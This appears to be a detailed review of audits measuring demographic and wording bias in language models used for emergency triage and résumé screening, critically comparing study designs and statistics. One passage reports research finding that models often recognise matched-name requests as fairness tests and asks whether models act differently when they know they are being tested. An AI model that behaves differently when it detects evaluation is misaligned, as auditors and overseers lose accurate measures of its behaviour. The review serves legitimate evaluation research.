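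A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), added a comparison with physicians. Ten physicians and five older models answered the same three questions about original and rewritten cases, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The rewrites were milder than in the earlier study, such as adding "really" to a complaint about sore arms. GPT-4o was correct in 91.7% of decisions on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the tone became more emotional.

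Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over changes to tone and gender, accuracy fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. MedGemma was the most stable model but started with the lowest accuracy.

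The models in *Sense and Sensitivity* tended to recommend more unnecessary care after a patient's case was rewritten, so emotional wording doesn't always reduce care. The main results show that these models are more sensitive to wording than physicians are, but because they combine male and female patients, they don't show whether the effect differs by sex.

### Remarks that play down the symptoms

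ChatGPT Health is a consumer service from OpenAI that answers health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with test results and other measurements and one without. Its four possible recommendations were to manage the problem at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, and go to the emergency department now.

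The researchers ran all 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. For half the cases, physicians had judged two neighbouring triage levels acceptable. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with the remark and 3.3% without it. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary for clinicians, reports that the shifts were towards less urgent care.

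The odds ratio for this effect was 11.7, with an interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The statistical model compares answers within each case, so this doesn't mean shifts were twelve times as common. Few of these shifts could have been clear errors. Most of the cases fell between "24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and 99.5% of the answers for those cases were at an acceptable level.

The remark did not significantly affect undertriage in urgent cases with a single correct level. The rate was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, the opposite of what one would expect if the remark caused the service to miss emergencies.

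Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the remark as "someone minimizing symptoms". The study did not vary who that person was, so it can't show whether a relative's opinion has more influence than the patient's own. An auditor could test this by attributing the same sentence to the patient, a husband, a wife and a friend in separate versions of the case.

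A test can also have a relative report the whole case. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 24% of the messages came from someone other than the patient. The researchers used these reports partly for patients who were unlikely to write for themselves, such as those with marked confusion, so comparing them with patients' own messages would mix the effect of the narrator with that of the illness.

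Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. In urgent cases with one correct triage level, undertriage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for other patients. The rates were also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men. The interval for each odds ratio ran from 0.5 to 7.5, so the test can't rule out a large bias. The prompts stated race only for Black patients, so the test compared them with patients whose race was unstated.

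None of the study's eight planned tests measured whether the remark had a stronger effect for Black patients or women. The design included the combinations needed to check this, but only 40 recommendations shifted in the cases with two acceptable levels, too few for a reliable answer.

### How the answer format affects the result

The best-known result from the ChatGPT Health test is that the service undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers about just two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service undertriaged the patient in 33 of those answers, 28 of them about asthma. It sent every patient with a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta to the emergency department.

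The required answer format may have contributed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave other models a similar asthma case 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 sent the patient to the emergency department 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

The pattern reversed when the researchers tested six models on the original study's four emergency cases. Undertriage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in free text, and 21% when they had to answer those messages with a letter choice. Every free-text answer counted as undertriage recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in the "24–48 hours" category. An auditor should therefore check how the scoring converts free-text advice into a triage level before attributing undertriage to the model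 or the patient's wording.

For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health was right in 65.6% of answers when the case included measurements and in 4.7% when it didn't. A group with less access to testing could therefore receive more unnecessary referrals, even if the service gave the same advice for identical records.

### When an equal effect falls unequally

In a hypothetical example, a model advises a clinic visit for 80% of patients who describe their symptoms plainly and 70% of those who hedge, regardless of sex. All the patients are equally ill and need a visit, but women hedge more often than men.

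| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Write hedged messages | 60% | 30% |
| Advised to visit after a plain message | 80% | 80% |
| Advised to visit after a hedged message | 70% | 70% |
| Advised to visit overall | 74% | 77% |

Changing "woman" to "man" in any of these messages would not change the advice, so an ordinary matched-pair audit would find no bias. Yet the model misses 3 percentage points more of the women who need a visit. The gap is the effect of hedging multiplied by the difference in how often each group hedges:

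10 points × (0.60 − 0.30) = 3 points

This is an unequal outcome without unequal treatment. If hedging instead lowered the visit rate by 12 points for women and 8 for men, the model would also be treating them unequally. The gap would become:

(0.60 × 12) − (0.30 × 8) = 4.8 points

Of this, 3 points come from women hedging more often and 1.8 from the model reacting more strongly when they do.

To test whether hedging changes the advice more for one sex than the other, an auditor needs four versions of each message: plain and hedged, each from a woman and a man. This test needs roughly four times as many cases as a test for an average effect of the same size, which is one reason a study can clearly show that presentation affects the advice without showing whether the effect differs between groups.

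Measuring how often each group hedges requires real messages, not invented ones. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research linking both hedged and dramatic language with female authors, but that research doesn't measure how patients write to a particular hospital. The auditor would also have to check that patients who hedge are as ill as those who don't, because someone who writes "maybe a bit short of breath" may be understating a serious problem or accurately describing a mild one.

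## What hiring audits have found, and why they disagree

Some researchers have found that language models favour White and male applicants, others that they favour Black and female applicants, and others have found no clear difference. Their studies used different models, tasks, identity cues and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues varied only the model, so their audit is the best one for comparing models.

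### Fourteen models, one test

Every model judged the same 24,024 pairs of Black-named and White-named applicants for entry-level US jobs. The mix of firms matched that in Kline, Rose and Walters' field experiment. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of male and female applicants. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White or male applicants, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female ones. The "yes" rates come from the race comparison. An asterisk marks a gap that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of models.

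| Model | Release date in the study | "Yes" rate | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
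| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

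GPT-3.5 was the only model that clearly favoured White or male applicants. Seven of the 13 later models favoured Black-named applicants, and the other six showed no clear racial gap. Nine of the 12 later models in the sex comparison favoured women.

Most of these gaps are small. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest racial gap, had an impact ratio of about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku is the exception. If its 25% is the average for both sexes, it advanced about 28% of the women and 22% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

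Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across model generations, but their older generation contains only one model. They also suggest that the gap first reversed and then moved towards zero as training methods improved. This fits the three GPT models they cite but not GLM-5.1, the newest model, which has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. A model's size may matter as much as its release date, since two Llama models released four months apart differ by almost three points.

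The researchers report that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women, and they see this as a sign of a common cause in training. Across the 13 models in both comparisons, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3, but it falls close to zero (−0.07) without GPT-3.5, so the relationship depends entirely on one old model.

In the tables, GPT-oss-120b's "yes" rate was 13% in the race comparison and 45% in the sex comparison, although both used the same postings. The study doesn't explain this difference, which makes the model's racial gap hard to interpret. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a year too early. Neither problem changes the direction of the results.

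### What that test leaves out

Gao and colleagues used only one short prompt, which gave no duties or requirements for the job. With so little to compare an applicant against, a model might rely more on the name than it would with a full job description.

The models also had to answer in one word, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 family. Reasoning could affect the scores. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two newer models, Black-named applicants' advantage in hiring scores fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a five-point scale, but the second estimate is too imprecise (−0.071 to 0.088) to show that reasoning caused the drop.

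A yes-or-no decision also depends on both a model's bias and its strictness. Suppose two models each mark every Black applicant down by one point, but one rejects the weakest 9% of applicants and the other rejects half. If most applicants score near the middle, the penalty will change more of the stricter model's decisions, even though both models are equally biased. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants and Claude 3 Haiku 25%, so the sizes of their gaps aren't directly comparable. Differences in strictness are less likely to explain why the direction of the gap changed.

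### Four audits of GPT-3.5

If the age of the model explained the disagreement, audits of the same old model should agree. Four teams tested GPT-3.5, and they don't.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a language model score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work history, education and skills at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

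These small differences can affect who passes, because many scores lie near any cut-off an employer might choose. About 35% of applicants scored 80 or more. With that cut-off, compared with White men, the chance of passing was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men.

Gaebler and colleagues, who used real teaching applications, also found higher marks for women, but their minority applicants did better than White ones. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with several changes:

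- They reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back.
- They removed the step in which the model summarised the candidate.
- They left out the interview transcript.
- They replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.
- They told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

The general pattern persisted each time, and many of the changes were small enough to be sampling error.

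| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Task | Sex favoured | Race favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Men | White |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Women | Black among women, White among men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Score from 1 to 5, after a summary | Women | Minority applicants |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Men | Unclear, because the cues included other details |

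GPT-3.5 therefore does not consistently favor men. OpenAI updated the model several times, so the teams may have tested different versions. But studies of the same version have also disagreed. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two such résumé-screening studies. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

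The date alone is also a poor explanation for the disagreement, given other work from 2024. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.

### Searching, scoring, deciding and setting pay

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that the task matters. In its tests, a woman's name helped a candidate in hiring but not in pay. The model and the résumé were the same for both tasks, so neither can explain the difference.

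Comparing tasks across studies is riskier. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when making hiring decisions in Gao and colleagues' study, but gave higher salaries to the male versions in Keita and colleagues' study. The salary gap probably came from the gendered descriptors rather than the names, so the two studies mostly measured responses to different cues, and the difference in task may not explain their opposite results.

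The task also affects whether an audit can detect bias. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model, fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no test that doesn't detect the loss of three required qualifications would also miss a small effect of a name. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested résumés with the names removed, most models shortlisted everyone, so their selection rates couldn't differ between groups. Scores for minority and Anglo candidates did vary, but any common gap between the groups was below 0.13 points out of 100.

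Vohra and Ravikiran found no bias in a yes-or-no hiring test of five models. Black-named applicants were selected 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, with an interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. But the test used only 12 base résumés, and if few of those were borderline, a name had few chances to change the decision.

The best-known result in the opposite direction comes from a study of résumé retrieval. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 public résumés. Three embedding models ranked the résumés by similarity to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and the researchers tested whether the top-ranked résumés were evenly divided between groups. The models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and female names in 11.1%. In some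 comparisons, they disadvantaged Black men in every test.

These percentages are the share of tests with a significant result and don't measure the size of the gap. Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests, so the percentages correspond to about 23 and 3 tests. Wilson and Caliskan matched names by how often they appear in a large body of text, and a different matching method could change whether Black or White names were favored in most tests. Shortening the résumés, which made the name a larger share of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

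The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) called three embedding models built on Mistral-7B "state-of-the-art large language models", which readers could mistake for chatbots. When Gaebler and colleagues had a chat model from the same family score applicants, they found smaller racial gaps than in most other models and no comparable preference for White names. This contrast suggests that the task or the later training matters more than the underlying model's age, although the résumés and names also differed.

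Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* argues that tests of open models could approximate the behaviour of commercial hiring tools. That is plausible for tools that search résumés with similar models, but not for tools that score them with a chat model.

### Different groups and different cues

Averaging over men and women can hide a racial gap. In An and colleagues' study, Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than White applicants overall, but Black women scored 0.16 points higher than White women, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower than White men. An audit with only female names and one with only male names could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

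VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports results from this test on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. The lower scores for Black men conflict with the idea that models after GPT-3.5 stopped favouring White applicants.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same demographic groups. The cues changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and the choice of cue could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

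### Country and prompt

There is little evidence on whether results differ by country. Roy and colleagues gave Indian résumés either surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which are constitutionally protected groups, or other surnames. They found no significant difference in how four open-weight models scored or shortlisted the résumés. They cite one earlier Indian study in which models shortlisted more people with dominant-caste names and another that found no significant effect of caste-associated names. Rozado's results disagree with those of the Indian study that eWeek reported, but this doesn't show whether country matters because the two studies also differed in other ways.

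Tests within the United States come closer to isolating the effect of place. Moving the teaching job to West Virginia changed little. An and colleagues found a larger advantage for women and a smaller penalty for Black men in California and New York than in Florida, Georgia and Texas. The researchers acknowledge that five states are too few to attribute these differences to politics. To isolate the effect of country, an auditor would need to use the same résumés and models and change only the job's location.

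Small changes of wording don't seem to explain why the audits point in opposite directions. Gaebler and colleagues' checks suggest this, and An and colleagues also got similar results after adding a full job posting, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their scoring prompt. One seemed to lower Black-named applicants' scores by 0.32 points, but those names had mistakenly been assigned to weaker applications. When each group had the same applications, neither paraphrase changed the racial gap by more than 0.02 points.

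Changing a prompt's content can have larger effects. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that inclusive job advertisements favoured non-White candidates, while "cultural fit" language disadvantaged them in some models. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Disability and age

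Few hiring audits include disability. The largest of these is *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), in which 29 models each made 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex and race, and whether they reported a disability.

The 20 chat models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. The estimates imply that, given two otherwise identical candidates, the models would choose a woman over a man about 53% of the time, a Black candidate over a White one 52% of the time, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one 48% of the time. The disability penalty was larger when the résumé listed no work experience, but still much smaller than among human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in the field experiments that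 Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

Wilson and Caliskan cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT gave the top rank to a résumé mentioning a disability-related award in only 25% of cases, although an award should normally help.

Wang and colleagues found no significant interaction between sex, race and disability. The effect of being a Black woman, for example, was about the sum of the separate effects of race and sex. An and colleagues, by contrast, found a penalty for Black men, but the two studies used different tasks, and one stated race while the other signaled it through names.

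These audits provide no matched-pair estimate for age, because Gao and colleagues and Keita and colleagues kept age the same in both versions of a profile. This omission is serious because, according to a review that Keita and colleagues cite, human employers discriminate against older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Age is also harder to test than race. A 60-year-old with the same ten years of experience as a 35-year-old has an unexplained gap in their work history, and filling it would change their qualifications.

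### Overcorrection or an effect of the test

One explanation for the reversal is that developers overcorrected for bias during post-training, when they train a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove bias at this stage caused the preference for women and minority applicants. Gao and colleagues propose a similar cause.

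Wang and colleagues compared ten chat models with the same models before post-training. After post-training, the advantage grew by 396% for women and 413% for Black candidates, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew by 152%. This is the strongest evidence for overcorrection because each comparison uses closely matched models.

However, the models barely responded to anything in the résumés before post-training. Post-training made the advantage for women about five times as large, but it also made the effect of qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Much of the increase may therefore come from the models learning to do the task at all. The disability penalty shrank relative to the effect of qualifications.

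The earlier versions also slightly favoured women and Black candidates. Post-training therefore enlarged an existing preference in these models rather than reversing a preference for White men. The models are all newer than GPT-3.5, so the comparison can't show what post-training did to that model.

The other explanation is that models behave differently when a request is obviously a test. Gao and Kreiss found that prompts that mention gender can change a model's answers about gender. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe the purpose of requests they had received. When a request contained four applications that differed only in name, 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. None did when it contained a single application, with an upper limit of 2%.

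This weakens the test-setting explanation for Gao and colleagues' results, since their models saw one applicant at a time. The explanation fits Wang and colleagues' results better, because their résumés stated race, sex and disability in a separate block. But signs of a test might affect a model's decisions even if its output doesn't mention a test. Karvonen and Marks' result is evidence against the explanation, because the preference for Black and female candidates appeared when the prompt became more realistic.

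A better experiment would use versions of one model saved before, during and after post-training. Each version would judge the same matched pairs twice, once with a short audit prompt and once with an employer's full prompt. If overcorrection causes the gap, the gap should grow at a particular stage of training and remain under the full prompt. If the test setting causes it, the gap should largely disappear under the full prompt.

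Wang and colleagues examined the safety-training examples for Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Examples supporting equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than those about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This fits the pattern of advantages and penalties but doesn't show that the imbalance caused it. Researchers could get stronger evidence by removing or rebalancing those examples, retraining the model and checking whether the advantages and penalties change.

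## What triage audits have found, and when a difference is justified

A patient's age, sex or pregnancy can change how dangerous a symptom is, so a triage model should sometimes respond to these details. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the model should respond to a detail, as well as test whether it does. In hiring, auditors can assume that an applicant's race or sex should never change the decision.

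### Nine models and 1.7 million recommendations

One of the largest audits of emergency decisions appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own institution, reports that nine models judged 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and made more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that they were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental-health assessment for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients.

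An earlier preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on the size of these effects. Its 500 invented cases each had 23 versions that stated an identity and a control version that didn't. The table compares results for the stated identities with those for the control, averaged across all nine models.

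| Decision | Patients | Difference from the same case with no stated identity |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent or non-urgent | Black, Native American, homeless and transgender | Urgent 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often |
| Further tests | High-income | More advanced tests |
| Further tests | Low-income | Fewer or simpler tests |
| Where to treat the patient | Arab, Black, Middle Eastern, homeless and transgender | Hospital admission more often |
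| Mental-health assessment | Bisexual, gay, homeless and transgender | Recommended 2.5 to 32.2 points more often |

The effects on urgency are small enough that they may reflect random variation. Each model answered each version once at its default settings, which normally include random sampling. The average gap between an identity group and the control, ignoring direction, ranged from 0.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.3 for GPT-4o. If 5% of answers changed between identical runs, 500 cases would produce an average gap of about 0.8 points by chance, so the smallest gaps could be entirely random. The evidence for the published study is stronger, since *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that its patterns remained after correction for multiple tests.

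Random variation can't explain the largest mental-health effects. In one case, most of the models recommended a mental-health assessment under some descriptions of a 45-year-old who had hurt their back lifting a heavy box, though two physicians found no clinical reason for one. But "heterosexual" was among the descriptions that had this effect, in this case and in three of the other four published examples. The models may have been reacting partly to any mention of sexuality, and comparison with a control that states no identity can't rule this out. Comparing gay patients with heterosexual ones is a better test, and the preprint still reported more referrals for LGBTQIA+ patients.

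The published study's most quoted result is that some LGBTQIA+ groups received these recommendations six to seven times as often. *AI health literacy* describes this as a comparison with "other groups", which is hard to reconcile with the preprint, where LGBTQIA+ patients received them only about 32% more often than heterosexual patients. A ratio of six or seven makes more sense as a comparison with how often physicians thought an assessment was necessary.

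### When the diagnosis is unclear

A later study found some effects in the opposite direction. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 100 invented cases of dizziness. Each case had a neutral version and 33 that added a description of the patient. Each model answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, for a total of 2.04 million answers across all the models.

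Compared with the neutral version, the models recommended a mental-health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients, 9.1 points less often for Black homeless patients and 12.2 points less often for Black transgender women. They recommended brain imaging 4 points more often for low-income patients. Omar and colleagues had found that models recommended mental-health assessments more often for homeless patients and testing less often for low-income ones. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the studies used different models and complaints. But an auditor can't assume that a bias found for one complaint will run in the same direction for another.

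The differences were largest in ambiguous cases and smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. Clearer information may therefore reduce the differences without necessarily making a model less responsive to identity. Suppose a description of a patient's identity always multiplies the odds of a referral by 0.61. A referral rate of 50% would fall to 38%, while a rate of 5%, in cases where the symptoms make a referral unlikely, would fall to 3%. The description has the same effect on the odds in both situations, but it changes far fewer decisions when the symptoms are clear.

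### Race, insurance, housing and language

Hospitals can run open models on their own computers, which keeps patient records in-house. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models on 352 real emergency visits by children. Each model assigned an ESI level to the original case, then to versions with one added line about the child's circumstances. The prompt included an instruction to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details, so any bias occurred despite that instruction.

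The researchers also fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 117,000 cases labelled with the triage levels nurses had assigned. The table shows the percentage of cases that each added line moved to a less or more urgent level.

| Added line | Original model: less urgent | Original model: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
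| Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Hispanic | 6.8 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Asian | 10.2 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Private insurance | 18.5 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| No insurance | 14.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Both models gave identical answers in five repeat runs, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. But even adding "speaks English" changed 19% of the original model's ratings, which suggests that almost any added text could change them. It is therefore better to compare the ratings produced by two added lines on the same subject.

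By that standard, the original model showed little bias between Black and White children. The line "White" moved a net six children to a less urgent level, and "Black" moved a net seven. Housing had a much clearer effect. Describing children as homeless moved 55 to a more urgent level, compared with two for stable housing. Needing an interpreter moved 60, compared with 17 for speaking English. As in some of Zhang's tests, signs of disadvantage tended to raise urgency and signs of advantage to lower it.

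The fine-tuned model's percentages are harder to interpret because each child accounts for 0.28 points. "White" lowered the urgency for 12 children and "Black" for nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Private insurance lowered it for 27 and no insurance for 14. If all 14 were among the 27, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be about 1 in 4,000. If the two groups didn't overlap, it would be about 6%. The study reports neither the overlap nor confidence intervals, so the insurance effect remains uncertain.

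Across all types of added line, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed ratings from 16.0% to 5.3%. The fine-tuned model still responded to important new information. When the added line reported that the child was having a seizure, it moved every case to a more urgent level, while the original model moved 86%. The fine-tuned model also changed few ratings on 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, but this is weaker evidence because its training data included 245 handbook-style cases and the two sets may overlap.

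Neither size nor medical training made a model reliably stable. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger general model, and MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model, each changed their ratings in 41% of comparisons. In a text-only version of MedGemma, adding a line about race or language changed 55% of ratings by more than one level. These ratings moved both up and down, which suggests a general failure to handle added text more than a consistent preference for one group.

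### Combinations of sex and race

As in hiring, a bias in triage can affect some combinations of sex and race and not others. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, made 12 versions of each of 190 emergency records, one for each sex in each of six racial groups. They tested seven older models at temperature zero. The table gives the average ESI level for four of the 12 combinations, where a lower number means a more urgent case.

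| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 2.75 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 2.33 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.47 | 2.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.87 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |

GPT-4o-mini rated White women as about 0.3 levels more urgent than White men but showed no similar gap between Black women and Black men. The largest gap was between White men and Native Hawaiian women, whom the model rated at an average level of 2.38.

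Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or their combination in Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. White men had the lowest priority, or shared it, in only three of the seven models. These results don't support the paper's claims that every model was biased and that White men were always the lowest priority.

The averages may also exaggerate the gaps. Every GPT-4o-mini figure in the full results is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests that the averages cover 65 patients instead of 190. If those 65 were only the patients whose rating changed, the gap of 0.66 levels between White men and Native Hawaiian women would shrink to about 0.23 across all 190. The figures for GPT-4o and the two Claude models fit even smaller groups.

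Not every model favors women, either. Young and Matthews found that DeepSeek-V3.1 more often gave the less urgent triage level to the female version of a case.

### Measuring the model or the nurse

All these audits measure how a model treats patients. *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) introduced the sex-swap method to measure how nurses treat them, using four models trained to imitate nurses in Bordeaux. If the nurses had rated women as less urgent than similar men, a model that imitates them well should do the same.

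*Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), from the French medical research institute Inserm, reports that the models gave about 5% of women a less critical rating than they would have given them as men, and 1.8% a more critical one. The gap was larger when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and smaller when the nurse had more experience.

In their follow-up, which added the Boston records, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found a smaller effect. They estimated that the female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive the less urgent rating in Bordeaux, and 2.2 points more likely in Boston. Changing the patient's sex altered 8.4% of the Bordeaux ratings, but most of those changes cancelled out, leaving an average difference of about one-hundredth of a triage level.

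Two findings suggest that this gap came from the nurses' decisions. First, it was close to zero when the nurse was a man, whereas a general bias in the model should have appeared whoever the nurse was. However, the model had information about the nurse's sex and could have exaggerated a weak pattern in the records. Second, a smaller model that the team trained only on Bordeaux records had a similar tendency to lower women's urgency, which it couldn't have learned from general internet text.

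Neither finding proves that nurses treat women and men differently in practice. The trained model's ratings were about as close to the nurses' as nurses' ratings are to one another's, and the many remaining disagreements could produce a one-point gap. The researchers also didn't repeat the training to see whether the gap would return. A direct test would be to have nurses triage the original and sex-swapped records, with no nurse seeing both versions of the same case.

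### Which patient facts should change urgency

Lee and colleagues counted any effect of sex or race as bias, though they acknowledged that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. A more precise rule, though it leaves some cases open, is that a fact should change a patient's urgency if it changes the risk of a dangerous illness or of getting worse while waiting, unless a more direct fact in the record already accounts for that risk.

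| Patient fact | Should it change urgency? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes, when it changes the medical risk | A resting pulse of 140 is usually normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult. |
| Pregnancy | Yes, when it changes the medical risk | After a minor car crash, a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant needs prompt monitoring even if she feels well, because the placenta may be damaged. |
| Insurance | No | Two women have identical asthma attacks and one is uninsured. If she has run out of medicine, that matters, but it would matter equally for an insured patient. |
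| Sex | Yes for conditions that depend on anatomy, otherwise disputed | Sudden lower abdominal pain in a teenage boy could be a twisted testicle, which needs treatment within hours. |
| Housing | Disputed | A homeless man with a small infected cut is no more urgent than anyone else with that cut. If he slept outside in freezing weather, he may have hypothermia, so staff should check his temperature and alertness. |
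| Race | Rarely, and disputed | Severe pain from a sickle cell crisis calls for level 2. The disease is more common in Black patients, but the diagnosis should decide the level for a patient of any race. |

Whether a patient's sex should affect triage is disputed when a disease is more common in one sex but occurs in both. A real difference in risk justifies a different decision only if it takes the patient across a threshold. Suppose that, among patients with a particular kind of chest pain, 12% of men and 8% of women are having a heart attack. A model could be statistically right to give men a higher risk score, but if the hospital assigns level 2 to any patient whose risk is above 2%, both men and women should be at level 2.

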